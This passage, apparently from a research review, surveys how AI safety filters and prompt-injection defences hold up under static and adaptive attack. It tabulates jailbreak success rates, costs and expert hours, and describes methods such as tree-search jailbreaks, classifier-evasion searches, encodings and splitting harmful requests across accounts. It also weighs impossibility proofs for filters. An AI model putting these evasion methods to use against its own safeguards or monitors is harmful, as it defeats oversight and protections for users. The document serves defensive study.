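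Developers could make the rule for unfinished checks depend on the action, so that an agent may keep reading a document but may not send money or delete files. They could also give each user a separate share of the guard's computing time, so one planted document doesn't delay everyone. A linear probe like Anthropic's avoids this attack because it does a fixed amount of computation per token, but an attacker could still try to overload the larger classifier behind it by sending many suspicious exchanges.

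### When the added surface outweighs the protection

The usual reply to these findings is that a model without safeguards is more vulnerable, and for harmful requests the evidence supports this. McKenzie and colleagues tested clearly harmful requests on a model with the best of their filters. An existing attack that worked well on the unfiltered model never succeeded. Their own staged attack succeeded 71% of the time, still less often than the older attack did without the filters, and it took 507 hours of computing on high-end chips to prepare. However, the filters were allowed to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which would be too many for most products.

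The reply is weaker for denial of service. An unfiltered model may still refuse harmless requests if someone provokes it, as GPT-4o sometimes did, but it has no separate filter that attackers can trigger to block users' requests. Whether a filter is worth this extra risk depends on how much harm it prevents. In the threshold example, before the attack, the filter blocked about 53 harmless requests for every harmful one. The provoked false alarms raise that to about 111 if the threshold stays the same. Either ratio could be acceptable in a filter against biological weapons, but even 53 to one may be too high for a filter that screens for insults.

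A hospital or a security team that needs answers immediately loses more from a blocked request than someone planning a holiday. The risk is also higher if the system reads material from strangers, or if its guard is an open-weight model that attackers can study on their own computers.

The comparison with an unguarded model also assumes that the company would otherwise have released the same model for the same work without a guard. This isn't always true, since Anthropic offered Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners. Zhou and colleagues note that coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code use guard models to approve actions automatically. If a person used to approve those actions, the guard should be compared with that person's judgement, and a guard that attackers can mislead or stall could leave the user less safe than before.

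## What attack tests show about narrow and general defences

A defence can stop nearly every attack in a static test and still fail against an adaptive attacker who gets a few dozen tries.

The results differ so much because an adaptive attacker gets feedback. Suppose an attacker has to make four choices, such as style and language, each with ten options, and only one of the 10,000 combinations works. A fixed test of 100 random combinations has a 1% chance of including it, so the defence will almost certainly get a perfect score. An attacker who can tell whether each change helped can settle one choice at a time and needs at most 40 tries. Without feedback, the same attacker would need about 5,000 tries on average.

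Researchers learned this from image classifiers several years before they began testing chatbots. Many attacks on these classifiers use the gradient, which indicates how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's output. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that some defences only hid the gradient. The usual attacks then failed, but images that could fool the classifier still existed, and an attacker could find them with other methods. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) argued for adapting the attack to each defence in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*.

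### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on language models has largely ignored this lesson. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

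In every attack, the attacker proposed some candidates, tried them on the defended system and used the most promising to write the next batch. In some experiments a language model learned to do this by trial and error. In others it rewrote the best earlier attempts, with a limit of 800 queries per target. The team also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

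The team tested eight of the defences on a common benchmark, in which an AI agent does office and travel tasks and reads text that an attacker has planted. The results in the table are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a language model trained to resist planted instructions.

| Type of defence | Defence | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Median queries to succeed | User's tasks completed |
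|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Instructions in the prompt | Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |
| Separate filter | PromptGuard 2 | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Separate filter | Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
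| Separate filter | PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Secret check | MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

The defences added little to the effort a successful attack required. Even against PIGuard, the most resistant defence, the median successful attack took only 46 queries. PIGuard also nearly halved the share of tasks the agent completed, so some of its protection probably came from preventing the agent from working at all.

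The results for GPT-5 Mini show how a static test can make a defence appear to provide protection that it doesn't. The static attack never worked on this model, even with no defence, while the adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time. A developer who added any of these defences and ran only the static test would have recorded a perfect score. Spotlighting did reduce the adaptive attack's success rate to 47%, and PIGuard reduced it to 49%, although the team expects that an attacker with a larger budget would do better.

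The other four defences did no better. The adaptive attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds an optimised instruction to the prompt. It succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which train the model on attacks. Data Sentinel uses a secret word to check whether planted text has taken control of a model. The attacker got past this check and made the model perform a different task with over 80% accuracy.

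Several of these defences are designed to be general. MELON, for example, checks the effect of the planted text rather than its wording. It runs the agent again with an unrelated request, and if the agent takes the same action both times, MELON treats the planted text as the cause. On one model, the attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about this method and 95% of the time when the attacker did. So even a defence that ignores wording can become less effective once attackers know how it works.

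People were more successful than the automated search. In each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares a crowd with one automated attacker, but the best individual to attempt all 29 also did slightly better than the search, with 75%.

In one part of the contest, people attacked six models with and without PromptGuard 2. A larger share of attempts succeeded with the filter than without it for five of the six. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. These rates depend on who attempted each challenge and how often, so they don't prove that the filter made the models easier to attack, but they provide no evidence that it helped.

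The paper's main limitation for jailbreaks is that the team tested ten of the 12 defences only against prompt injection. They tested the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, with jailbreaks, but neither is a separate filter. In a prompt injection, a planted instruction may ask the agent to send an ordinary email, which is harmful only because the user didn't want it, so a filter has nothing dangerous to detect in the text itself. A filter against weapons information has an easier job in this respect, because a useful answer must contain the information.

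### Published jailbreaks against filtered models

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) reach a much more favourable conclusion about filters in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. They took ten published jailbreak methods, most of which researchers had tested only on models without filters, and tried them on seven models with a filter checking both the prompt and the answer. They used 417 harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on matching topics. At least one of the six filters could detect nearly every attack.

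The table shows how often three of the attacks on GPT-4o got past each filter, whether or not they obtained a harmful answer. Without a filter, these attacks obtained harmful answers to 41%, 71% and 43% of requests, in column order. The false alarms are for the harmless requests, which were sent without a jailbreak.

| Filter | Prompt refined by tree search | Request written as code | Gradual conversation | False alarms |
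|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 35% | 41% | 23% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 28% | 13% | 4% | 6% |
| InjecGuard | 63% | 0% | 48% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 21% | 100% | 3% | 12% |
| o3, an OpenAI reasoning model | 2% | 2% | 1% | 14% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

PromptGuard caught every attack, but it also flagged every harmless request, so its perfect record doesn't show that it can tell them apart. This was the 2024 version, not the one that Nasr and colleagues tested. o3 is better evidence for the paper's conclusion. It caught nearly all the attacks, though it took about 250 times as long as Llama Guard and cost almost one cent per exchange. Its false alarm rate would be lower on ordinary traffic, because the harmless requests in this test were close to harmful ones. One harmless request, for example, asked for a tutorial on the history of bomb technology.

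The attacks failed against filters partly because their designers had tried to beat only the model. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that filters do best against attacks not explicitly designed to get past them. In the tree-search attack, for example, a language model revises its prompts according to the target model's answers. If the target included a filter, the attacker would also learn which prompts the filter blocked and could revise those too. Nasr and colleagues also gave their search the filter's confidence score.

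A static test can show that a defence is bad, because anyone can reuse a published attack that gets through. It can also compare filters on the same prompts, measure false alarms on ordinary prompts and show whether an update has undone earlier protection. But it can't show that a defence is robust. If none of 1,000 attacks succeeds, a tester can be 95% confident that the success rate for attacks from the same source is below about 0.3%. The test gives no such limit for attacks from a different source, and an adaptive attacker will look for those.

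### The same models under both kinds of attack

Few tests use both static and adaptive attacks on the same models with the same harmful requests. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) did this with 7,826 requests and three Anthropic models, including Fable 5.1 from September 2026. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer as harmful.

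| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewrite, without feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search that adapts to the model's answers | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The percentages exaggerate the difference between the fixed disguises and the tree search, because each request got six disguises but only one search. The disguises worked on at most 1.0% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5, assuming no request succeeded with more than one disguise. The search therefore succeeded on at least eight times as many requests for Opus 4.8 and 23 times as many for Fable 5, usually after only one or two rounds of revision.

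The persuasive rewrites also used no feedback, but they worked far more often than the disguises. A static test's result evidently depends heavily on which attacks its designers include.

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, did worst. Across the two kinds of attack that all three faced, the success rate was 2.7% on Fable 5 and 8.2% on Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. Many of the requests concerned subjects that Anthropic's biology and cybersecurity classifiers don't cover. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, where persuasion worked on 45.6% of requests. The results may therefore reflect its refusal training more than its filters.

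Fable 5 resisted the tree search better than Opus 4.8 mostly because it declined to reply more often. On the prompts they answered, the search succeeded at nearly the same rate, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Declining more often may also leave ordinary users with fewer useful answers, but Franco's test couldn't measure this because it used only harmful requests.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

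FAR.AI's leaderboard ranks models by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. For the full report, *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke known jailbreaks down into 67 components, which can form over 100 million combinations. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. The requests covered five areas of threat: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber. A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any of these areas.

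| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |

For Grok 4.5, about one random combination in 16 was universal, so an attacker would soon find one. For the two models where the team found no universal jailbreaks, it calculated a statistical lower limit on the cost of finding one. Even if about one combination in 330 worked, a search of 1,000 could find none by chance.

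The count is probably too low for the weaker models. In a check against human judgements, the team's automatic graders missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. If those misses were spread evenly, a combination that worked on 95% of requests would score only about 73% and would not count as universal. However, the graders didn't check whether the harmful instructions were accurate, so some of the counted jailbreaks may have been of little use.

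The expert's choices raised the share of universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 from 6% to 77%. The expert still chose static attacks, without regard to any particular model. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the target's responses because running them for every request would have cost too much. They describe their standard as a minimum that models should meet and don't treat a pass as proof of security.

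This kind of test can miss attacks that work. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, using either random or expert-chosen combinations, but specialists at the UK AI Security Institute had broken the model's cybersecurity safeguards that spring in about six hours.

The institute also broke GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing before release, partly because its specialists had inside information. They also tested long tasks and changed their attacks in response to what they saw, while FAR.AI sent mostly single messages through an ordinary chat interface. FAR.AI also tested the model in mid-July, after OpenAI had worked to fix the reported jailbreaks.

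The comparison between models is more reliable than the dollar figures, since every model was tested with the same attacks. A strong filter on one model does less to prevent harm if the attacker can switch to a weakly protected model of similar ability. For example, someone whom Claude refuses can try Grok. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks on Grok 4.5 cost about $24 to find, and some of the components were available through a quick web search.

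### How much work experts need

Time is another measure of an attack's difficulty. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that biological misuse attacks took 40 times as much expert effort on the later of two models. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute's jailbreaking team, gives what appear to be the underlying times, about 10 minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one.

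This is real progress, but the ratio makes it look more precise than it is. The team broke the earlier model with a public attack it already knew, so the 10 minutes don't include the work of inventing the attack. The comparison also covers only two models. Davies calls time a rough measure and says his team is working on better ones. Time is a rough measure partly because the testers' skills and tools also improve, so seven hours of their work in 2025 could represent a stronger attack than seven hours a year earlier.

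The time needed to jailbreak a model also depends heavily on the type of harm. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He attributes the difference to developers' investment in protecting a small set of subjects. FAR.AI found similar unevenness in successive versions of Grok. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better overall in the other four areas. A developer can therefore truthfully report strong protection against biological weapons while users easily get other harmful answers from the same model.

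Greater capability alone does not make a model much harder to jailbreak. In a public competition run by the institute and the company Gray Swan, models' scores on difficult science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies concludes that dedicated work on safeguards, such as separate classifiers and extra training, has so far made more difference than capability.

### What a jailbroken model can still do

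A jailbreak that gets past a filter may still be of little use if disguising the request confuses the model. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks for this effect, most of them developed by experienced testers against real safeguards. They compared the model's accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology, with and without each jailbreak.

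Under jailbreaks, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Claude Opus 4.6 with the most thinking time lost an average of 7.7%, so if it normally answered 80% of the questions correctly, it would answer about 74% correctly under a typical jailbreak. More capable models lose less partly because they can decode ciphers that smaller models can't.

The loss was greater on questions that needed more reasoning and grew with the amount of text the jailbreak added to the prompt. In a preliminary test on a multi-step task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by 40% on average. Jailbreaks may therefore reduce performance more on long tasks than on single questions, though OpenAI's best jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol barely affected the model's performance on cybersecurity tasks.

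Averages understate the danger, because attackers can choose the jailbreak that reduces the model's performance least. The strongest in the study was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search for text that makes the classifier pass a request without altering the request itself. Zhu and colleagues used it against Anthropic's deployed classifiers on three models. It got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the classifier, and the models lost less than 5% of their normal score. Opus 4.6 with the most thinking time lost about 2%.

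The researchers wanted to know whether attackers who evade the classifier more reliably must also lose more of the model's ability. They found no such trade-off for this method. A complex cipher, by contrast, evaded the classifiers 52% to 92% of the time but lowered the model's score by about a third. The team recommends that developers not count on jailbreaks making a model less capable when they argue that it is safe to release.

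This is also the clearest evidence here that an adaptive attack can defeat a broad classifier, not only the narrower filters in the study by Nasr and colleagues. But the evasion test did not measure whether the models then gave harmful answers.

### Comparing the two kinds of defence

The table compares three narrow defences with three general ones, using results from this and earlier sections. "None found" means that no published figure turned up.

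| Defence | Result under static attack | Cost under adaptive attack | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: Llama Guard 2 retrained on six attack families | Attack success fell by 99.6% on known versions and 93.6% on variants | None found | Slight rise on ordinary conversations |
| Narrow: Anthropic's patch for "fix this code" | Blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time | None found | Higher, but no rate found |
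| Narrow: PIGuard, against prompt injection | 0% success | Median of 46 queries when the attack succeeded | No separate rate found; tasks completed fell from 74% to 39% |
| General: the practical version of Constitutional Classifiers | 4.4% success | One clear universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours of public attempts | Refusals of real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points |
| General: o3 as a filter | 1% to 2% of the three attacks on GPT-4o passed | None found | 14% of harmless requests on sensitive topics |
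| General: GPT-5.6 Sol's full safeguards | No universal jailbreak in 1,500 combinations | Often hours for experts with inside information | About 1% of benign biology requests |

The narrow defences look at least as good as the general ones on static attacks. We should expect this when the test resembles the examples the developers used to build the defence. We can't tell from the false alarm figures which kind is better, because the tests used very different sets of harmless requests.

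The general defences seem to have their largest advantage against adaptive attacks, where attackers needed hours instead of a few dozen queries. But PIGuard is a small filter against prompt injection, while Anthropic and OpenAI spent far more on defences for a few dangerous subjects. OpenAI also used several layers. We can't tell from these figures how much of the extra resistance comes from covering more wordings and how much from the larger investment. Attackers needed a median of 20 queries to bypass MELON, which was also meant to work regardless of wording.

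A fair test would put a narrow defence and a general one on the same model, tune both to the same false alarm rate, and give attackers the same time and information. Testers would also need to train new attacks against each defence, as Tseng and colleagues did for each patched Go program. The empty cells for the two patches matter most, because a developer deciding whether to patch or rebuild a filter needs to know how long the patch will last once attackers start working on it.

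## Whether a complete filter is possible in principle

Attack tests can reveal holes in a filter but can't prove that it has none, so several researchers have looked for mathematical proofs of what filters can and can't do. The proof that a US government institute announced in June 2026 is the most prominent, but it establishes less about filters than the others do.

### The NIST argument

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Apostol Vassilev (2026), a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a proof based on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. NIST said the proof shows that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust" against adversarial prompts.

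In the early 20th century, several mathematicians hoped to derive all of mathematics from a small set of starting assumptions. Gödel proved in 1931 that this is impossible. Any consistent set of rules that a machine can check, and that covers basic arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. Adding one of those statements to the rules doesn't help, because the larger set has unprovable truths of its own.

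Vassilev's argument runs as follows.

1. An organisation's policy divides prompts into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A system is aligned if it processes the acceptable prompts and blocks the others, and secure if attackers can't force it out of alignment. A universally robust system would be secure against every possible prompt.
2. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text.
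3. A guardrail is a "checker". It receives a statement and a proposed proof, and it approves the statement only if the statement is true and the proof is valid. Vassilev includes written policies, classifiers and monitoring under this heading.
4. For every checker, there is a true statement connected with the unacceptable prompts that the checker can't verify, whatever proof it receives. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

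The last step uses Gregory Chaitin's later version of Gödel's theorem, which is about the length of computer programs. The statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits" is true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer and each outputs at most one prompt.

Suppose a checker could verify, for some unacceptable prompt, that only programs longer than n bits can output it. A program could then search through all unacceptable prompts and all proofs until it found a verified case, and output that prompt. This program needs about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed part. If n is a million and the fixed part takes 10,000 bits, the program is about 10,020 bits long, yet it outputs a prompt that only programs longer than a million bits can output. This is a contradiction, so no checker can verify such a statement once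 n is large enough.

### Where the proof falls short

A filter only has to determine whether a prompt is unacceptable, not how long a program must be to output it. Suppose a policy bans every prompt that contains the word "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts, and a checker can't prove how complex most of them are. A filter that searches for the word still blocks all of them and nothing else. This would be a poor policy, but Vassilev's theorem is supposed to hold for any policy.

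The proof relies on a search program that could itself serve as a perfect filter. The program goes through every unacceptable prompt up to a certain length before it tries longer ones, so it must be able to distinguish unacceptable prompts from acceptable ones.

A filter that blocks everything is also a counterexample to NIST's summary, taken literally, because it is finite and no prompt gets past it. Vassilev's definitions exclude this useless filter by requiring that an aligned system process acceptable prompts and that a checker never be wrong. The filter wrongly treats harmless prompts as unacceptable.

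The argument also assumes that a prompt gets through if the checker can't prove it unacceptable. A developer could instead let through only prompts that the checker can prove acceptable. Unprovable prompts would then be blocked, so users would lose some answers but attackers couldn't exploit the gap.

Deployed classifiers don't fit the definition of a checker either. A classifier is finite, and its parameters could loosely be called a set of rules, but it scores text instead of verifying a proof, and it flags some harmless text and passes some harmful text. We can't use a theorem about checkers that are never wrong to predict which prompts a fallible classifier will miss.

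Vassilev gives a second version of the proof for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. In one of its two cases, the statement that is supposed to be true but unverifiable is false. A perfect filter must exist for these systems, because the unacceptable prompts form a finite list. The list would be far too long to write down, since there are about 10¹⁴³ possible prompts of exactly 100 characters, even if they use only 26 letters and the space. Vassilev is right that no organisation could test every prompt, but this is a practical obstacle and doesn't follow from Gödel's theorem.

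### Policies that no filter can enforce exactly

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove a more relevant result. If a model can produce any finite text, a filter that blocks every forbidden output and no allowed ones can exist only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always work out whether an output is forbidden. Any such algorithm can itself serve as the filter.

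If the policy is undecidable, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. If a filter made only finitely many, a programmer could fix them with a list of exceptions, and the corrected filter would decide the policy, which no algorithm can do. This applies to any program that always gives a verdict, including classifiers and guard models. A filter can block everything forbidden under an undecidable policy, but only if it also blocks infinitely many permitted outputs.

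A filter can always detect the word "bomb", but no filter can determine for every program whether it will ever do something harmful. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) gives the example of a program that looks for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when he wrote. A filter that correctly judged every program of this kind could also tell whether any given program will ever stop running, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this.

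Real systems have limits on length and time, so every policy of this kind is decidable and an exact filter can exist. However, that filter can be too slow to use. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about what a program does within a time limit must, for some programs, run for nearly as long as the limit.

These theorems also don't show that filters make mistakes often. Amer and colleagues prove that, for any fixed pattern of use, some filter blocks every forbidden output and blocks permitted ones as rarely as we like. It passes only the outputs on a long enough list of permitted ones. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the difficulty comes from programs designed to cause it, rather than from typical ones.

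It is less clear how far the results apply to ordinary language. Amer and colleagues extend their results to harmful instructions, but only for an idealised recipient who carries out any instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory. A policy against "help with weapons" cannot be classed as decidable or undecidable until someone specifies precisely what it forbids.

They also warn that excessive blocking can do harm, because a blocked answer might have contained a warning or a remedy. The "fix this code" dispute was partly about this harm.

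### Whether an attacker can find the bypass

We usually consider passwords useful even though every password-protected account has a string of characters that opens it. A random 12-character password, chosen from the 94 characters on a standard keyboard, has about 5 × 10²³ possibilities. At a million guesses a second, finding it would take about 7.5 billion years on average.

The same distinction applies to filters. Suppose two filters each miss one prompt in a trillion. The first filter's misses are scattered without any pattern, so an attacker who pays a tenth of a cent per try would spend about a billion dollars on average to find one. The second filter's responses let the attacker see when a prompt is getting closer to a miss, so a few dozen tries may be enough. Because a proof that a bypass exists would apply equally to both filters, we need to measure attack costs to decide which one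 is worth using.

Vassilev accepts this distinction. He points out that his proof doesn't show attackers how to find an attack, and he recommends constant searches for new attacks, continuous updates, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly. His goal is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have. Experience with attacks and patches supports this advice, which would be just as sensible if Gödel's theorem were irrelevant to filters.

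Wolf et al. (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a similar result for the model itself. Roughly, if a model has any chance of behaving badly, some prompt can bring that behaviour out. This is a limit on refusal training rather than on separate filters.

### Harmful wholes made from harmless parts

A filter may classify every message correctly and still fail to prevent harm. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) point out that a user can ask for parts of something harmful in separate conversations and put them together elsewhere. Ransomware, for instance, consists of functions that also appear in ordinary software. A filter that checks only one request has no information about what the user will combine the answer with.

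To assemble a forbidden text from permitted parts, a user has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. For example, any forbidden text consists of permitted letters, but someone who could ask for the right letters in the right order would already know the text. The method helps most when the parts are hard to produce but it is easy to find out which ones are needed and how to combine them.

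*LLM Censorship* also contains a stricter result about filters that see only the model's answer. Suppose the model can encode its answer with any reversible code, which the user may know but the filter doesn't. Any answer could then be a coded version of a forbidden one. If the policy forbids coded versions as well, the filter has to block either everything or nothing.

That conclusion depends on treating a mere possibility as a violation. It also doesn't apply to a filter that reads the request and the answer together, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. Anthropic's exchange classifier is a filter of this kind.

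*Position* (2024), the later published version of the paper, recommends borrowing from computer security the use of access controls, which restrict what each user or program may do. A follow-up, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), concludes that any proper defence against harm assembled from parts will make the model less useful to harmless users, because the same knowledge has both good and bad uses.

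A developer can also look for related requests across conversations. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tested this on simulated cyberattacks in which one AI model divided the work among several others. The cross-conversation monitor caught 85.0% of the misuse, compared with 68.3% for a standard monitor. The cross-conversation monitor wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor would have had to wrongly flag 9.0% to catch as much misuse.

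This works only if the developer can tell which requests belong together. Suppose three accounts each ask for one part of a harmful project. The accounts could belong to three strangers or to one person, and the service's records could be identical in both cases. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that if the records are identical, no analysis of them can reveal whether somebody is combining the answers.

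Sun and colleagues tested ten defences on 91 harmful tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same kinds of parts. Each defence was allowed to block at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. All ten either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded these limits. In theory, a defence can do well if ordinary users keep recognisable accounts and attackers always use new ones, because a new account is then a warning sign. But they found that this advantage disappears if attackers can retry and learn from what the service blocks. They conclude that the developer needs something more, such as reliable links between accounts and people, a cost for opening new accounts, or control over how people use the answers.

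### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Developers usually want a filter to use much less computation than the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that such a filter can miss some harmful prompts no matter how much it is trained. Their proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which someone can create quickly but nobody else can solve without a set amount of computing time.

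In a small example of such a puzzle, the solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77. The answer is 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can use a shortcut from number theory and calculate 2⁴ instead. If 77 is replaced by a number hundreds of digits long and there are billions of squarings, the person who chose the two factors can still get the answer quickly, but cryptographers believe that everyone else has to do the squarings one after another.

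If such puzzles exist, there is a model for which anyone can easily generate harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from harmless ones. Each harmful prompt hides a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. The theorem covers only filters that pass most harmless prompts and have no access to the model's internal calculations.

Unlike Vassilev's proof, this one shows that finding a bypass can take little computation, but only for a model built for the purpose. Ball and colleagues admit that the model's behaviour may be contrived. They argue that an outside filter should work whatever model is behind it, so one counterexample is enough. The counterexample rules out a filter that needs little computation and is guaranteed to work with every model, but it doesn't show that every model in use has such a weakness. The title of Quanta Magazine's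 *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is therefore too strong.

Real filters have a less extreme version of the problem. In a small test in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), the published version of the paper, Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of jailbreak prompts in plain text and 66% to 88% of the same prompts in five simple encodings. These figures count prompts that passed the filter, whether or not the model would have answered them. Wei and colleagues had warned of this gap between safeguard and model.

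A developer could use a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues set this option aside because the developer would have to make sure the filter itself was safe, and might as well use it in place of the model. However, a company might reasonably pay for a second powerful model that only judges requests, at least for the most dangerous subjects.

A linear probe may solve the problem with less compute. The theorem about outside filters doesn't cover probes, because they read the model's activations. If the model has decoded a hidden request, a probe may be able to detect this from the activations, but nobody has proved that it always would.

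Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on filters that check the model's answer, even when the filter is more powerful than the model. The proof assumes harm that neither the filter nor the model can recognise in a reasonable time, such as the distant consequences of a complicated business plan. It doesn't apply to plainly written instructions for making a weapon, which a competent filter can recognise immediately.

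### What the limits leave possible

The results affect narrow defences and general safeguards differently.

| Result | Which defences it limits | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Vassilev: some truths about prompts are unprovable | Neither kind directly, because the truths concern program length | Raising attackers' costs and updating continuously |
| Amer and colleagues: no exact filter for an undecidable policy | Mainly general safeguards that judge what a text or program will cause; a narrow filter for set phrases can be exact, but only about those phrases | Low error rates in ordinary use, and exact control of specified actions |
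| Glukhov and colleagues: harmful wholes from harmless parts | Both, if they judge one message at a time | Judging whole conversations and restricting access |
| Sun and colleagues: requests from accounts that nobody can link | Both, even if they keep a full history | Verifying users and making new accounts costly |
| Ball and colleagues: filters much weaker than the model | Both, if they work from outside the model | Stronger filters, checks on the model's activations, and output filters for harm that is easy to recognise |

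Exact control of actions is useful for AI agents. If a company forbids its agent from sending money to unapproved accounts, a monitor that detects every transfer and can stop it will enforce the rule perfectly, however an attacker words the instructions. Amer and colleagues prove that this works for any list of forbidden actions, as long as the monitor detects every action in time to stop it. Such a monitor doesn't help when the harm comes from what a person learns from an AI's answer.

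Continuous updating can work even if every version of a filter has a bypass, because it can limit how much of the time an attacker has a working one. Suppose an attacker needs 10 days to find a bypass and the developer needs 2 days to notice and close it. The attacker then has a working bypass for 2 days out of every 12, or about 17% of the time. If better safeguards lengthen the search to 100 days, the share falls to about 2%. That may be low enough to prevent an attack that needs weeks of help from the model, but not one that needs a single answer.
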